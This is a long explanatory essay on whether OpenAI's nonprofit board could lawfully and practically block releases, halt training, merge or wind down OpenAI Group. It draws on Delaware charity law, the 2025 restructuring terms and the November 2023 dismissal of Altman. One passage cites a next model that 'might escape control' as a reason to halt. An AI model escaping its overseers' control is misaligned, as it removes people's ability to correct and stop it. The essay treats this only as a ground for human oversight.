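# Can a nonprofit board that controls an AI developer pursue its mission by winding the company down or sabotaging it?

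## What would it mean for the board to stop its own company?

A nonprofit controls OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The nonprofit's directors must put its public mission, ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, ahead of investors' returns. After the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, a dispute inside the company raised the question of whether such a board could serve its mission by letting the company fail. The executive team told the directors that OpenAI would not survive unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Helen Toner, one of the directors, replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission.

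Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who sat on the board at the time, gave this account under oath in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and others. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says Toner put the point even more directly than his paraphrase, though he does not claim to remember her exact words. When a lawyer asked whether he had agreed with her, he said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at the time his answer was "definitely" no.

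Toner told her side to the *Wall Street Journal* that December. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reported that an OpenAI lawyer had warned her that Altman's dismissal might bring the company down, and that she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign immediately. She saw this as intimidation, and argued that even the end of OpenAI might fit the mission. She also insisted that the directors had wanted to strengthen the company. When she left the board, Toner (2023) wrote that they "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

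The board made a decision about who should run OpenAI. It never ordered the company to stop, though at least one director was prepared to accept collapse as a side effect. Deliberate closure differs from collapse because the board can at least try to choose where the people, computers and trained models go. When a company collapses, its staff go to whichever employers will hire them.

### A nonprofit in control of a company

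A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors make the key decisions and uphold its mission, and they may not take a share of its earnings, as a scholar of nonprofit accountability explains in The Conversation. A nonprofit can still control a business, but it needs the power to appoint and dismiss the business's directors, because whoever holds that power can ultimately decide what the business does. A mission-bound board is a governing body legally required to put a stated public purpose before investors' returns. OpenAI's board is the clearest case among frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

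Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, more than donors would give, and the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary under its control. Investors in the subsidiary could earn only a capped return, which for Microsoft was 100 times its initial investment of $1 billion. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, quotes OpenAI's 2019 announcement that investors and employees had agreed to put the company's obligation to its founding principles first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". These terms were in force when Toner made her remark, so anyone who had invested by then had notice that they could lose all their money if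 the mission required it.

The present structure dates from 28 October 2025. Taylor (2025), the board's chair, announced it in *Built to benefit everyone*. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (PBC), which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against stockholders' interests. Both have the same mission. The caps on profit are gone, and every shareholder, including the Foundation, now holds ordinary equity, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that when the deal closed, the Foundation held 26%, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the rest.

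The Foundation's control of the Group comes from its exclusive right to appoint every member of the Group's board, whom it can also replace at any time, and not from its 26% of the shares. The scholar in The Conversation is therefore wrong to infer from the 26% that the nonprofit has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. There are better reasons to doubt the Foundation's control. Not for Private Gain pointed out in a later assessment of the deal that the Foundation's right to dismiss the Group's directors, unlike its right to appoint them, is not exclusive. The two boards also have nearly the same members. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review that appeared a year after the deal, counted nine of the Foundation's eleven directors who also sat on the Group's board, so those nine would be both giving and receiving an order to stop the company. The two exceptions were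 Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety and joined in September 2026, and Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the committee of the Foundation's board that can block the release of a model.

The Foundation's finances also give its directors a reason to keep the company open. According to the Foundation's 2025 tax filing, which the *New York Times* obtained and Slashdot relayed in *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), its interest in OpenAI Group was worth about $167 billion at the end of that year, including about $140 billion in equity and $27 billion in rights to further shares. It had begun the year with about $14 million on hand. Its directors have committed $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI. Closing the Group would wipe out most of the money for this work, which would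 harm the mission as well as investors.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a related design. It is a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit board above it, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of its directors.

### The mission and its wording

OpenAI's mission is an outcome, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and the wording doesn't require OpenAI to build the technology itself. In its Charter, a statement of principles from 2018 that was still on its website in August 2026, OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It commits to trying to build such systems safely itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". It even promises to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI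 and to help that rival instead.

Not for Private Gain argues that building AGI is one means OpenAI has chosen to pursue its charitable purpose, and that the company's Articles of Incorporation, which state that purpose, put it above the means. The paper cites OpenAI's president, Brockman, who once said, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." He went on to say that the goal was for AGI to go well for the world.

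A reasonable case against closing the company also starts from the text. OpenAI needs influence over an outcome to "ensure" it, and a closed company has little. In its section on technical leadership, the Charter commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge because it holds that policy work and safety advocacy alone "would be insufficient". Altman reasoned similarly before the founding. He wrote in 2015 that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not"; if it was going to happen anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. The clause about aiding others is also narrower than it first appears, since it covers OpenAI's *work* helping somebody else to reach the outcome. A board that simply closed the company would still have to explain whom the closure had helped and how.

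On a fair reading, the mission allows the board to stop the company but does not recommend it. Toner's reply was defensible as a statement about what the words allow, but the wording cannot show whether ending OpenAI in November 2023 would have served the mission.

OpenAI's stated mission has also changed. American charities describe their mission each year on a tax form, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's forms for 2016 to 2024. In the earliest, OpenAI wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". From 2021 its stated mission was to build general-purpose AI itself, and in 2022 it added the word "safely", so the goal became AI "that safely benefits humanity". In the 2024 form, OpenAI cut the statement to one sentence about AGI benefiting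 all of humanity.

The loss of "safely" drew most of the attention. Gioino (2026) reported concern that OpenAI would care less about safety as it sought profit, and the scholar in The Conversation, who had noticed the change, argued that without an explicit mention of safety it would be hard to hold either board to account for it. A board that wants to stop the company can no longer point to that word, but the mission still implies safety, since an AGI that did great harm would hardly benefit all of humanity. The same edit also helps such a board by removing "build". Under the older wording, a director who proposed to close the company would have had to explain how this fit a mission to build something.

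OpenAI's leaders have since written about stopping in more general terms. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects that OpenAI will sometimes have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". He does not repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing.

### What the board could order

"Stopping" the company can mean several things, which differ widely in what would be lost and how easily a later board could reverse them. The table lists them from the mildest for the company to the most drastic.

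| Step | What the company would do | What would carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a release | Keep a finished model off the market | Training, research and the sale of earlier models |
| Pausing training | Stop training new models for a set time, or until it meets a safety condition | Sales and most research |
| Long halt | Neither train nor release new models for years, or ever | The company itself, on income from old products and on its reserves |
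| Merging with or assisting a rival | Hand over staff, research, computers or models | The work, under someone else's direction |
| Wind-down | Pay its debts, dispose of its assets and close | Nothing inside the company; its people and their knowledge go elsewhere |

A halt is any open decision to stop training or releasing models, temporarily or permanently, so the word covers everything in the table down to the long halt. The SSC can already block a release as one of its ordinary powers. A short block on a release or a short pause in training doesn't threaten the company's existence, but a long halt does, even if no one orders a closure. Investors will stop paying for idle computers, and researchers who want to train models will leave.

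The table ranks the board's actions by harm to the company, which indicates little about their effect on the world. A board that blocks a release keeps a dangerous model away from the public, but the model still exists inside the company, where staff can use it and thieves can try to steal it. A merger ends OpenAI's independence but could speed up the technology if the combined laboratory works faster than either did alone. The effect of a wind-down depends almost entirely on what happens to the assets. The most valuable of these may be the weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough computers can use to run the model. If the board sells the weights and the data centres to the highest bidder, the work will mostly continue under a new owner.

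Sabotage does not belong on this scale because it is defined by concealment, and its effect could be slight or ruinous. It means secretly slowing or damaging the company's work while appearing to support it. A director might, for example, underfund a project on a pretext or steer it towards a method that he expects to fail. Staff can refuse an open order, investors can challenge it in court, and rivals and governments can respond to it, but none of them can respond to a decision they do not know about.

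### May it, can it, should it

Arguments about the 2023 exchange tend to conflate three questions: whether the board is allowed to stop the company, whether it should, and whether it can enforce the order.

Whether the board may stop its own company is a legal question, and the lawyer was addressing it when telling Toner that she was about to breach her duties. The warning depends on the assumption that a director who lets the company fail breaches her duty. If that duty is to the mission, someone would first have to show that the mission needed the company to establish a breach.

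Even if the board has the legal right to order a halt, it may lack the power to enforce one. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless Altman returned, and threats of this kind made the executives' prediction of ruin credible. The prediction would have been just as credible if the board's legal position had been perfect. After a halt, the staff could move to a competitor and continue the same work there.

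Whether the board should stop the company depends on the consequences. Sutskever addressed this question when he said no for 2023 but allowed that the answer could be yes in extreme cases. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, also addressed it when he complained that the directors' beliefs could have delayed the benefits of AI for the world. To decide, a board has to judge how dangerous the technology is and what rivals would do if the company were gone. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of November 2026, Altman and Brockman want to keep building AI, but they also want limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, may surpass people. They therefore accept that AI development should not go beyond some point. It is harder to settle who decides where that point lies and whether one company's restraint would do any good there.

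These questions can have different answers, because a halt can be lawful and useless, or wise and impossible to enforce. The board still can't treat them as entirely separate, since a failed order can leave directors unable to act later. Toner, for example, had lost her seat by the end of November 2023 and could no longer vote to block the next model.

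## Does the law let the board stop or close the company?

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit can lawfully block a release or halt training if they have good reasons and decide carefully. OpenAI set up both the nonprofit and the company in Delaware, so Delaware law governs both, and under that law the nonprofit's directors owe their duties to a charitable purpose rather than to investors. The OpenAI lawyer who told Helen Toner in November 2023 that she was about to breach her duties therefore had a weak argument. It is harder for the board to close OpenAI Group, because formally dissolving it now requires the votes of stockholders who would lose money.

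### What the directors of a charity owe

Directors of an American charity, like those of any corporation, have a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and in Delaware they breach it only through gross negligence. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the organisation and not for themselves. Lawyers often add a duty of obedience, which obliges directors to carry out the purpose in the charity's founding documents, though some scholars treat it as part of the duty of loyalty. This distinction matters little for OpenAI, because its directors owe their duties to the nonprofit "in light of its charitable purposes", as Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz explain in *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries* (2024).

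Courts rarely overrule directors who keep to these duties. The leading Delaware case is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which the state's attorney general and others challenged a family foundation for giving up a large block of shares in a company led by the foundation's president. The Delaware Supreme Court judged the foundation's directors by the rules for corporations, not the stricter rules for trustees, and upheld the deal as fair. It also held that courts may not second-guess the wisdom of a charity's valid decisions, just as they may not for a business. Even if a judge disagreed with them about the danger, an AI charity's directors could rely on this deference if they studied the danger, had no personal stake in the decision and honestly concluded that the company should not build its next model.

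Under the same judgment, a charity's directors have a special duty to advance its purpose and protect its assets, because a charity exists for a limited purpose. They have no power to do anything that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to that purpose or puts the assets at risk. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* used that phrase to argue against ending the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, but a director could also use it to argue against releasing a model she believed to be dangerous.

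The board's duty regarding assets lets it give up even a very large sum if it can show that the sacrifice serves the mission. An opponent of closure would object that closing the Group would destroy most of the Foundation's wealth, but a charity that could never reduce its assets could not spend money on its purpose. In *Denckla v. Independence Foundation* (1963), which Aprill and colleagues cite, the Delaware court described the duty as one to use the property solely for the charity's purposes.

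In *Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital v. Spitzer* (1999), a New York court stopped a board that had failed to make such a case. The hospital's directors wanted to sell its buildings to a cancer centre and a property developer, close the hospital and spend the proceeds on outpatient clinics in poorer parts of the city. New York law required a judge to find that the terms were fair and that the sale would promote the charity's purposes. The judge refused to approve the sale because the hospital's founding documents committed it to running a hospital, and running clinics would have been a different activity. The directors had also decided to sell before they reconsidered the mission to fit the sale, and they had paid too little attention to alternatives that would have kept the hospital open.

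A New York trial court's decision does not bind Delaware judges, and Delaware has no general rule that a court must approve such a sale in advance. The case is still a good guide to what an attorney general might argue against closing OpenAI. How well the argument would work depends on the wording of the nonprofit's purpose. Its 2015 certificate of incorporation listed activities: the nonprofit was to "provide for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", which a board could hardly do by closing its laboratory.

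The later wording, which Chan Loui quotes in her own article, begins with the outcome that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including by conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research". A foundation that closed its company and paid for safety research elsewhere would still be doing something the clause names. If it spent everything on curing diseases instead, its case would look much more like the hospital's. Either way, its directors would need to start from the mission and record why milder steps, such as blocking a single release, would not be enough.

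### What investors agreed to before 2025

Under the structure that OpenAI adopted in 2019, the board had almost complete discretion. The nonprofit wholly owned an intermediary, OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the for-profit arm under an operating agreement. Delaware lets the members of an LLC write most of their own rules about duties, and OpenAI did so. Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, quotes the central clause, under which the company's duty to the mission and the Charter took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

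Investors also accepted unusually blunt warnings from OpenAI, printed in large purple boxes at the start of their paperwork, that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to do so. OpenAI advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

An investor who had signed this could not easily claim that the board owed him the company's survival. As manager, the board could also order a halt without asking stockholders. But Toner and her colleagues still had a duty of care. Directors who let the company collapse without considering what would happen to its staff and models might have breached that duty, even if they sincerely believed they were serving the mission.

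### The terms of October 2025

The restructuring replaced direct management with the usual relationship between a corporation and a controlling stockholder. On its own, this change would have considerably weakened the mission's legal position, because the directors of a public benefit corporation must by default balance the public benefit against stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain pointed out before the deal that replacing directors would not solve this problem, since the new directors would have the same duty. The attorneys general therefore asked for more than the power to replace directors.

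The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a contract with OpenAI that neither side can end alone. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists mostly the same commitments. Both confirm the Foundation's power to appoint and remove the Group's directors. The Foundation holds this power through its Class N shares, and only its own board can decide to give them up.

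On safety and security issues, the Group's directors must consider only the mission. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", and OpenAI had to write this rule into the Group's certificate of incorporation. The memorandum extends the rule to every decision that SSC members make in that role. The SSC also has an "effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

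Outside safety and security, the ordinary duty to balance still applies. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) expresses regret that the stricter rule does not expressly cover other areas where profit and mission could conflict, such as lobbying. As Not For Private Gain (2026) noted almost a year later, OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security" or the contract that sets out the SSC's approval right. Outsiders therefore cannot tell exactly where the SSC's authority ends.

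The attorneys general can enforce these duties against a board that does too little. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the SSC allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons, or if the Foundation kept directors who undermined the mission. The law may therefore sometimes require the board to stop a release. The mission even takes priority over California's interest in jobs, since OpenAI's promise in the memorandum to keep its headquarters in the state is subject to the Foundation board's ability to advance its mission.

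The restructuring did remove one important safeguard. OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI. Neither limit remains, so a board that halted the Group could no longer count on keeping an AGI out of commercial use.

### What each act would require

The simplest step is to block a release, which the SSC can do alone, without a stockholder vote or notice to the attorneys general. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that the committee had formally asked for two delays.

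The SSC's authority over training is less clear. It oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and development plainly includes training. But the strongest measure the memorandum names is "halting the release of models or AI systems". The SSC could argue that a pause in training is one of the safeguards it may require, while the Group could reply that a halt to release is the most the SSC can order. The unpublished contract may settle the point.

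If the SSC lacks this power, the Group's own board can order the halt, because Delaware gives a corporation's directors authority over its business. A company that stops training is not selling its assets or dissolving, so its stockholders get no vote, however long the halt lasts. Suppliers of computing power could still sue for what the Group had promised to pay them. If the money ran out, the directors could generally file for bankruptcy without a stockholder vote too, as long as they acted in good faith. Investors could therefore lose as much from a halt of several years as from a formal dissolution, but they would have less say in it.

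If the Group's directors refuse, the Foundation can replace them. It must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to certain major changes, but removing directors is not one of them. Most of the Group's directors must be independent of its management, which limits whom the Foundation can appoint. The Foundation also can't instruct the new directors to stop training, since each must make an independent judgment, but it can choose people who already believe that a halt is necessary.

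Investors other than the Foundation could weaken a board that was carrying out a halt, but they would struggle to replace it with one of their own. Holders of two-thirds of the Group's shares can also dismiss directors, though the investors cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26% when the deal closed, so the investors would need about nine-tenths of the remaining shares to reach two-thirds without it. They could not choose the replacements either, because only the Foundation appoints directors.

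Under Delaware's general rule, dissolving the Group takes two votes. A majority of the whole board must first resolve to dissolve it, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares must then approve. An unvoted share in effect counts against dissolution. The Group's certificate could set a higher threshold.

If every share has one vote, the Foundation's 26% is well short of a majority. With Microsoft's roughly 27%, it would have a narrow majority of about 53%. Without Microsoft, it would need slightly more than half of the 47% held by employees and other investors. These figures date from October 2025, and the Foundation's stake may have shrunk if the Group has sold new shares since then. Stockholders can close the company without a board resolution only if every stockholder with a vote consents in writing, which is even less likely.

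The mission-only rule binds directors, not stockholders, so Microsoft may vote to protect its investment even if every director believes the mission requires closure. The Foundation's right to approve major transactions lets it stop someone else from selling the laboratory, but doesn't let it force a closure. The Group needs the Foundation's written consent for any sale of material assets and for a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that in American investment documents usually covers mergers and sales of the company.

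Handing the Group to a more careful rival through a merger would normally require a stockholder vote. The Foundation would also have to approve the merger and give California at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. The Charter's promise to stop competing with such a rival and assist it would support the decision but not compel it because, as Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI did not include that promise in the Group's certificate of incorporation.

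Dissolving the Foundation would be easier but would do nothing to stop the AI, because the Group would carry on. The Foundation is a nonstock corporation, meaning it has no stockholders, so a majority of its directors can generally approve its dissolution unless it has members with a right to vote on the question. The Foundation would have to transfer or give up the special shares that let it appoint the Group's board, which are the best means a director has of stopping the company. Most of the 2025 protections last only while the Foundation holds those shares.

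### Where the money would have to go

Winding down the Group and dissolving the Foundation would send money to different people. A dissolved corporation pays its creditors first and then divides what is left among its stockholders. If the Group were wound down, the Foundation would receive about a quarter of the remainder and private investors would receive the rest, unless special rights attached to particular shares changed the split. The Foundation's part would remain charitable money. The Foundation would also lose its right to further shares, which depends on the Group's share price rising at least tenfold within 15 years.

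If the Foundation itself dissolved, its directors could not share out its property or return it to donors. Federal tax law requires such a charity's certificate to provide that any assets left after it pays its debts will go to another tax-exempt charity or to a government for public purposes. The directors could sell the shares first, but only at fair market value, and the same rule would apply to the proceeds. State law may be stricter. Aprill and colleagues cite Delaware cases that treat a charity's general assets as committed to that charity's own purposes, not just to charity in general.

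According to Chan Loui, a court must authorise any change to those purposes, after hearing from the attorney general, under a doctrine called *cy pres*. The existing purpose must have become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and the new one must be reasonably close to it. A board therefore cannot abandon the mission by dissolving the charity and starting again with its money.

The loss of billions for medical research counts against closing the company only to the extent that such research serves the nonprofit's legal purpose. When OpenAI proposed in 2024 to turn the nonprofit into a separate grant-maker for health care, education and science, Chan Loui replied that the nonprofit's purpose was specifically tied to controlling how the company develops AI. On that view, the Foundation's control of the company matters more than its wealth.

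Her argument can also support keeping the company open, because a nonprofit that closes its company loses what it was supposed to control. But she also reports that experts who fear the technology argue that OpenAI could pursue AGI more slowly and still keep to its purpose. Their argument supports a slower pace or a conditional halt better than it supports a permanent end.

### What investors could claim

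Investors generally cannot sue to enforce a charity's purpose. That is mainly the job of the attorneys general, although Aprill and colleagues think that former directors or a party with a court's permission might sometimes be able to sue. Investors would more likely sue as stockholders of the Group and argue that the Foundation had misused its control.

Delaware law does place duties on controlling stockholders. *In re Sears Hometown* (2024) concerned a retailer whose majority stockholder, Edward Lampert, opposed a plan by independent directors to liquidate part of the business. He used his votes to change the company's bylaws and remove two directors. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that a controlling stockholder who uses his votes to change a company's course may not harm the company or its other stockholders knowingly or through gross negligence. It also examined whether Lampert had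 acted in good faith, for a legitimate purpose and by reasonable means, and found that he had. He lost on a separate issue because he later bought out the minority stockholders at an unfair price.

A Foundation that replaced the Group's directors in order to close the company would be using its power much as Lampert did, but he wanted to preserve the company's value for stockholders, and the Foundation would be knowingly giving that value up. Merely refusing to approve a sale would be legally safer, because the court did not impose the same duty on a controller who votes to keep things as they are.

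A Delaware law passed in March 2025 protects controlling stockholders from paying damages for a breach of the duty of care, so the gross negligence rule is now much less of a threat. The law defines a controller to include anyone with the right to cause the election of a majority of the directors, so the Foundation qualifies despite its 26% stake. Controllers can still be sued for disloyalty and bad faith. Investors would sue on those grounds over a closure, since the board would know that it was costing them money.

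The mission-only rule is the Foundation's best answer. It is in the certificate that governs every share, and a director cannot sensibly be called disloyal for ignoring an interest she is forbidden to consider. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court held that someone who sits on two boards owes full loyalty to both companies. The rule also helps directors who sit on both boards here, because both roles require the same thing on a safety issue, though they may differ on an ordinary business decision.

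However, the memorandum applies the rule to the Group's board and the SSC, and does not mention the Foundation's full board when it votes as a stockholder to remove directors. A court might well extend the rule to that vote, because it would be odd to forbid directors to consider profit and then punish the Foundation for choosing directors who obeyed the rule. But an investor's lawyer would certainly point out the omission.

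The board's reasons for a halt also matter, because the rule covers safety issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise". Halting because OpenAI's next model might escape control would easily fit those words. It would be harder to justify a halt meant mainly to ease the pressure on rivals to hurry, since much of the danger the board hoped to reduce would come from other companies.

If a court decided that a halt fell outside the rule, the directors would have to balance the mission against investors' interests. Delaware's law on public benefit corporations protects their decision if it is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A well-documented halt would have a fair chance of passing that test, but a closure that wiped out investors would be riskier, particularly if the board had not tried milder measures first.

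### What the Musk verdict decided

Elon Musk's lawsuit might have clarified what OpenAI's leaders owe the charity. He accused them of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves by moving to a structure with a for-profit arm. As Gold and Delouya report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (2026), he asked the court to make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring. Undoing the restructuring could have restored the nonprofit's direct management of the company, giving the nonprofit a much simpler way to stop the company.

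Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had refused to decide the case for OpenAI before trial, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed the claims the same day. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), the jury found that any harm to Musk had occurred before the cutoff dates of August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, which differed by claim.

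The jury found that Musk had brought his claim too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that two law professors had testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, but neither the jury nor the judge ruled on their view. The verdict does not establish that OpenAI has kept to its mission. Nor does it establish that Musk tried to sabotage a competitor, although OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, presented it as proof of that. The verdict also does not affect the powers of the attorneys general, because they were not parties to the case.

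Even a ruling for Musk would not have answered every question about a halt. He complained that OpenAI's leaders had pursued profit at the charity's expense, while investors in a halted company would complain that the board had put the charity's purpose ahead of profit. A decision on the merits could still have shown how strictly courts will hold OpenAI to its purpose, and a board that wanted to halt the company would have been able to rely on that decision.

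Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His chances look poor. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, and Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thinks challenges to this kind of finding very rarely succeed. Even if Musk persuaded the appeals court that he had sued in time, it would most likely send the charitable-trust claim back to the trial court for a decision. The Ninth Circuit appeal that International Business Times described in July 2026 is from a separate case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

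## Would an order to stop be obeyed?

OpenAI's board could probably enforce a halt that executives supported, at least for some months. If executives opposed it, the board would have to persuade much of the staff, because the people who train the models can leave and continue the work elsewhere. The best evidence comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive and had to take him back within days, despite having full legal authority over the company.

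### November 2023, day by day

The board had six members that autumn: Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who worked at OpenAI, and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever says he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several departures from the board then gave him the opportunity.

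At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not check several of her claims with the people involved, and he testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

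On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the independent directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. Their public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Murati took over as interim chief executive.

On Saturday, or possibly Sunday, the directors discussed a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, and have Anthropic take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. He joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who run Anthropic, and recalled that they were excited but raised practical obstacles, though he did not know what these were. He was "very unhappy" about the idea. The other directors were much more open to it, and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended very soon after they began.

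The exchange between the executives and Toner about OpenAI's destruction also took place in the days after the dismissal. Sutskever disagreed with Toner. Ortutay and O'Brien report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026) that he signed a letter that week calling for Altman's return because he wanted to save the company from destruction.

On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had been pressing for Altman's return since Friday. On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. In a letter, OpenAI's employees threatened to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman, and said Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone.

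More than 700 employees, nearly the whole staff, signed the letter, according to Observer's *Inside OpenAI's 9-Person Safety Committee Led by All-Powerful Sam Altman* (2024). They included John Schulman, Lilian Weng and Matt Knight, who by the following spring ran OpenAI's work on alignment science, safety systems and security. Two senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Aleksander Madry, resigned without waiting for an answer and came back when Altman did.

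Late on Tuesday 21 November, the directors agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers joined him. No court had ordered the directors to reinstate Altman, and nobody had shown that the dismissal was unlawful.

### What Toner says the board was doing

Toner has denied that the directors wanted to slow OpenAI's work. She told the *Wall Street Journal* that the dismissal was about trust rather than AI safety, as Robison reported, and she has given much the same explanation ever since. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) describes a 2024 podcast interview in which she accused Altman of withholding information for years and sometimes lying to the board. She said the directors had not known that OpenAI was about to launch ChatGPT and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter."

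In video testimony for the May 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, Toner again described a pattern of behaviour with "no one single cause", involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. Stokel-Walker notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that an independent review had also attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns.

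The merger talks do not contradict her denial, since a combined laboratory might have worked faster. If Sutskever's memory is right, they suggest that Toner cared more about who led the work than about whether OpenAI survived as a separate company. His account warrants some caution because he was recalling events from two years earlier and had at one point, before the dismissal, supported removing Toner from the board. He also still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. But he was under oath and readily admitted what he did not know.

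### What a board controls and what it needs

A board has the legal power to appoint and dismiss executives, approve or refuse contracts, and decide what the company does with its property. But building a frontier model takes skilled researchers, vast amounts of computing power and the money to pay for both, and all of these can go elsewhere.

In November 2023 Microsoft could provide everything OpenAI's staff needed to continue their work. It had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, partly as computing power. It also had the right to use OpenAI's existing technology, so the researchers would not have had to start from nothing. Even if the board kept the company's name and legal control of its models, it could not stop the people who knew how to build the next model from leaving.

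Microsoft's job offer also made the threat to resign credible. An employee who quits alone gives up his salary and shares, and the company carries on without him. If almost all his colleagues are leaving and a rich company has promised to hire them together, he loses much less by quitting, and staying becomes the greater risk. The directors had not prepared for this. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way".

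A group that leaves an AI developer can build a major competitor to it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 because they doubted that it would develop AI safely, and they quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic is now one of OpenAI's main competitors.

A halt is easier to enforce inside the company than many other orders. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips running together for weeks or months, so the company can stop it by cutting off access to the machines. Employees who object could not continue the training on their own computers. But directors do not run the data centres, so the board still needs someone else to give the instruction. Executives who opposed the halt could delay it, interpret it narrowly or encourage the staff to revolt.

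A wind-down requires much more cooperation. Employees would have to secure the models, serve customers until their contracts ended and hand over the data centres. If most employees left in the first week, the company would collapse in the way the executives predicted in 2023.

### What 2023 leaves open

The board never ordered a halt, so the staff were protesting only the loss of a leader they wanted, for which the board had barely explained its reasons. They might react differently if the board showed them evidence that a particular model was dangerous, especially if respected researchers inside the company agreed.

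A halt could also provoke a stronger revolt than the one in November 2023. Changing the chief executive did not in itself stop employees' research or make their shares worthless, but a long halt could do both. We can't infer from the earlier revolt whether employees would accept these larger losses if the board gave better reasons.

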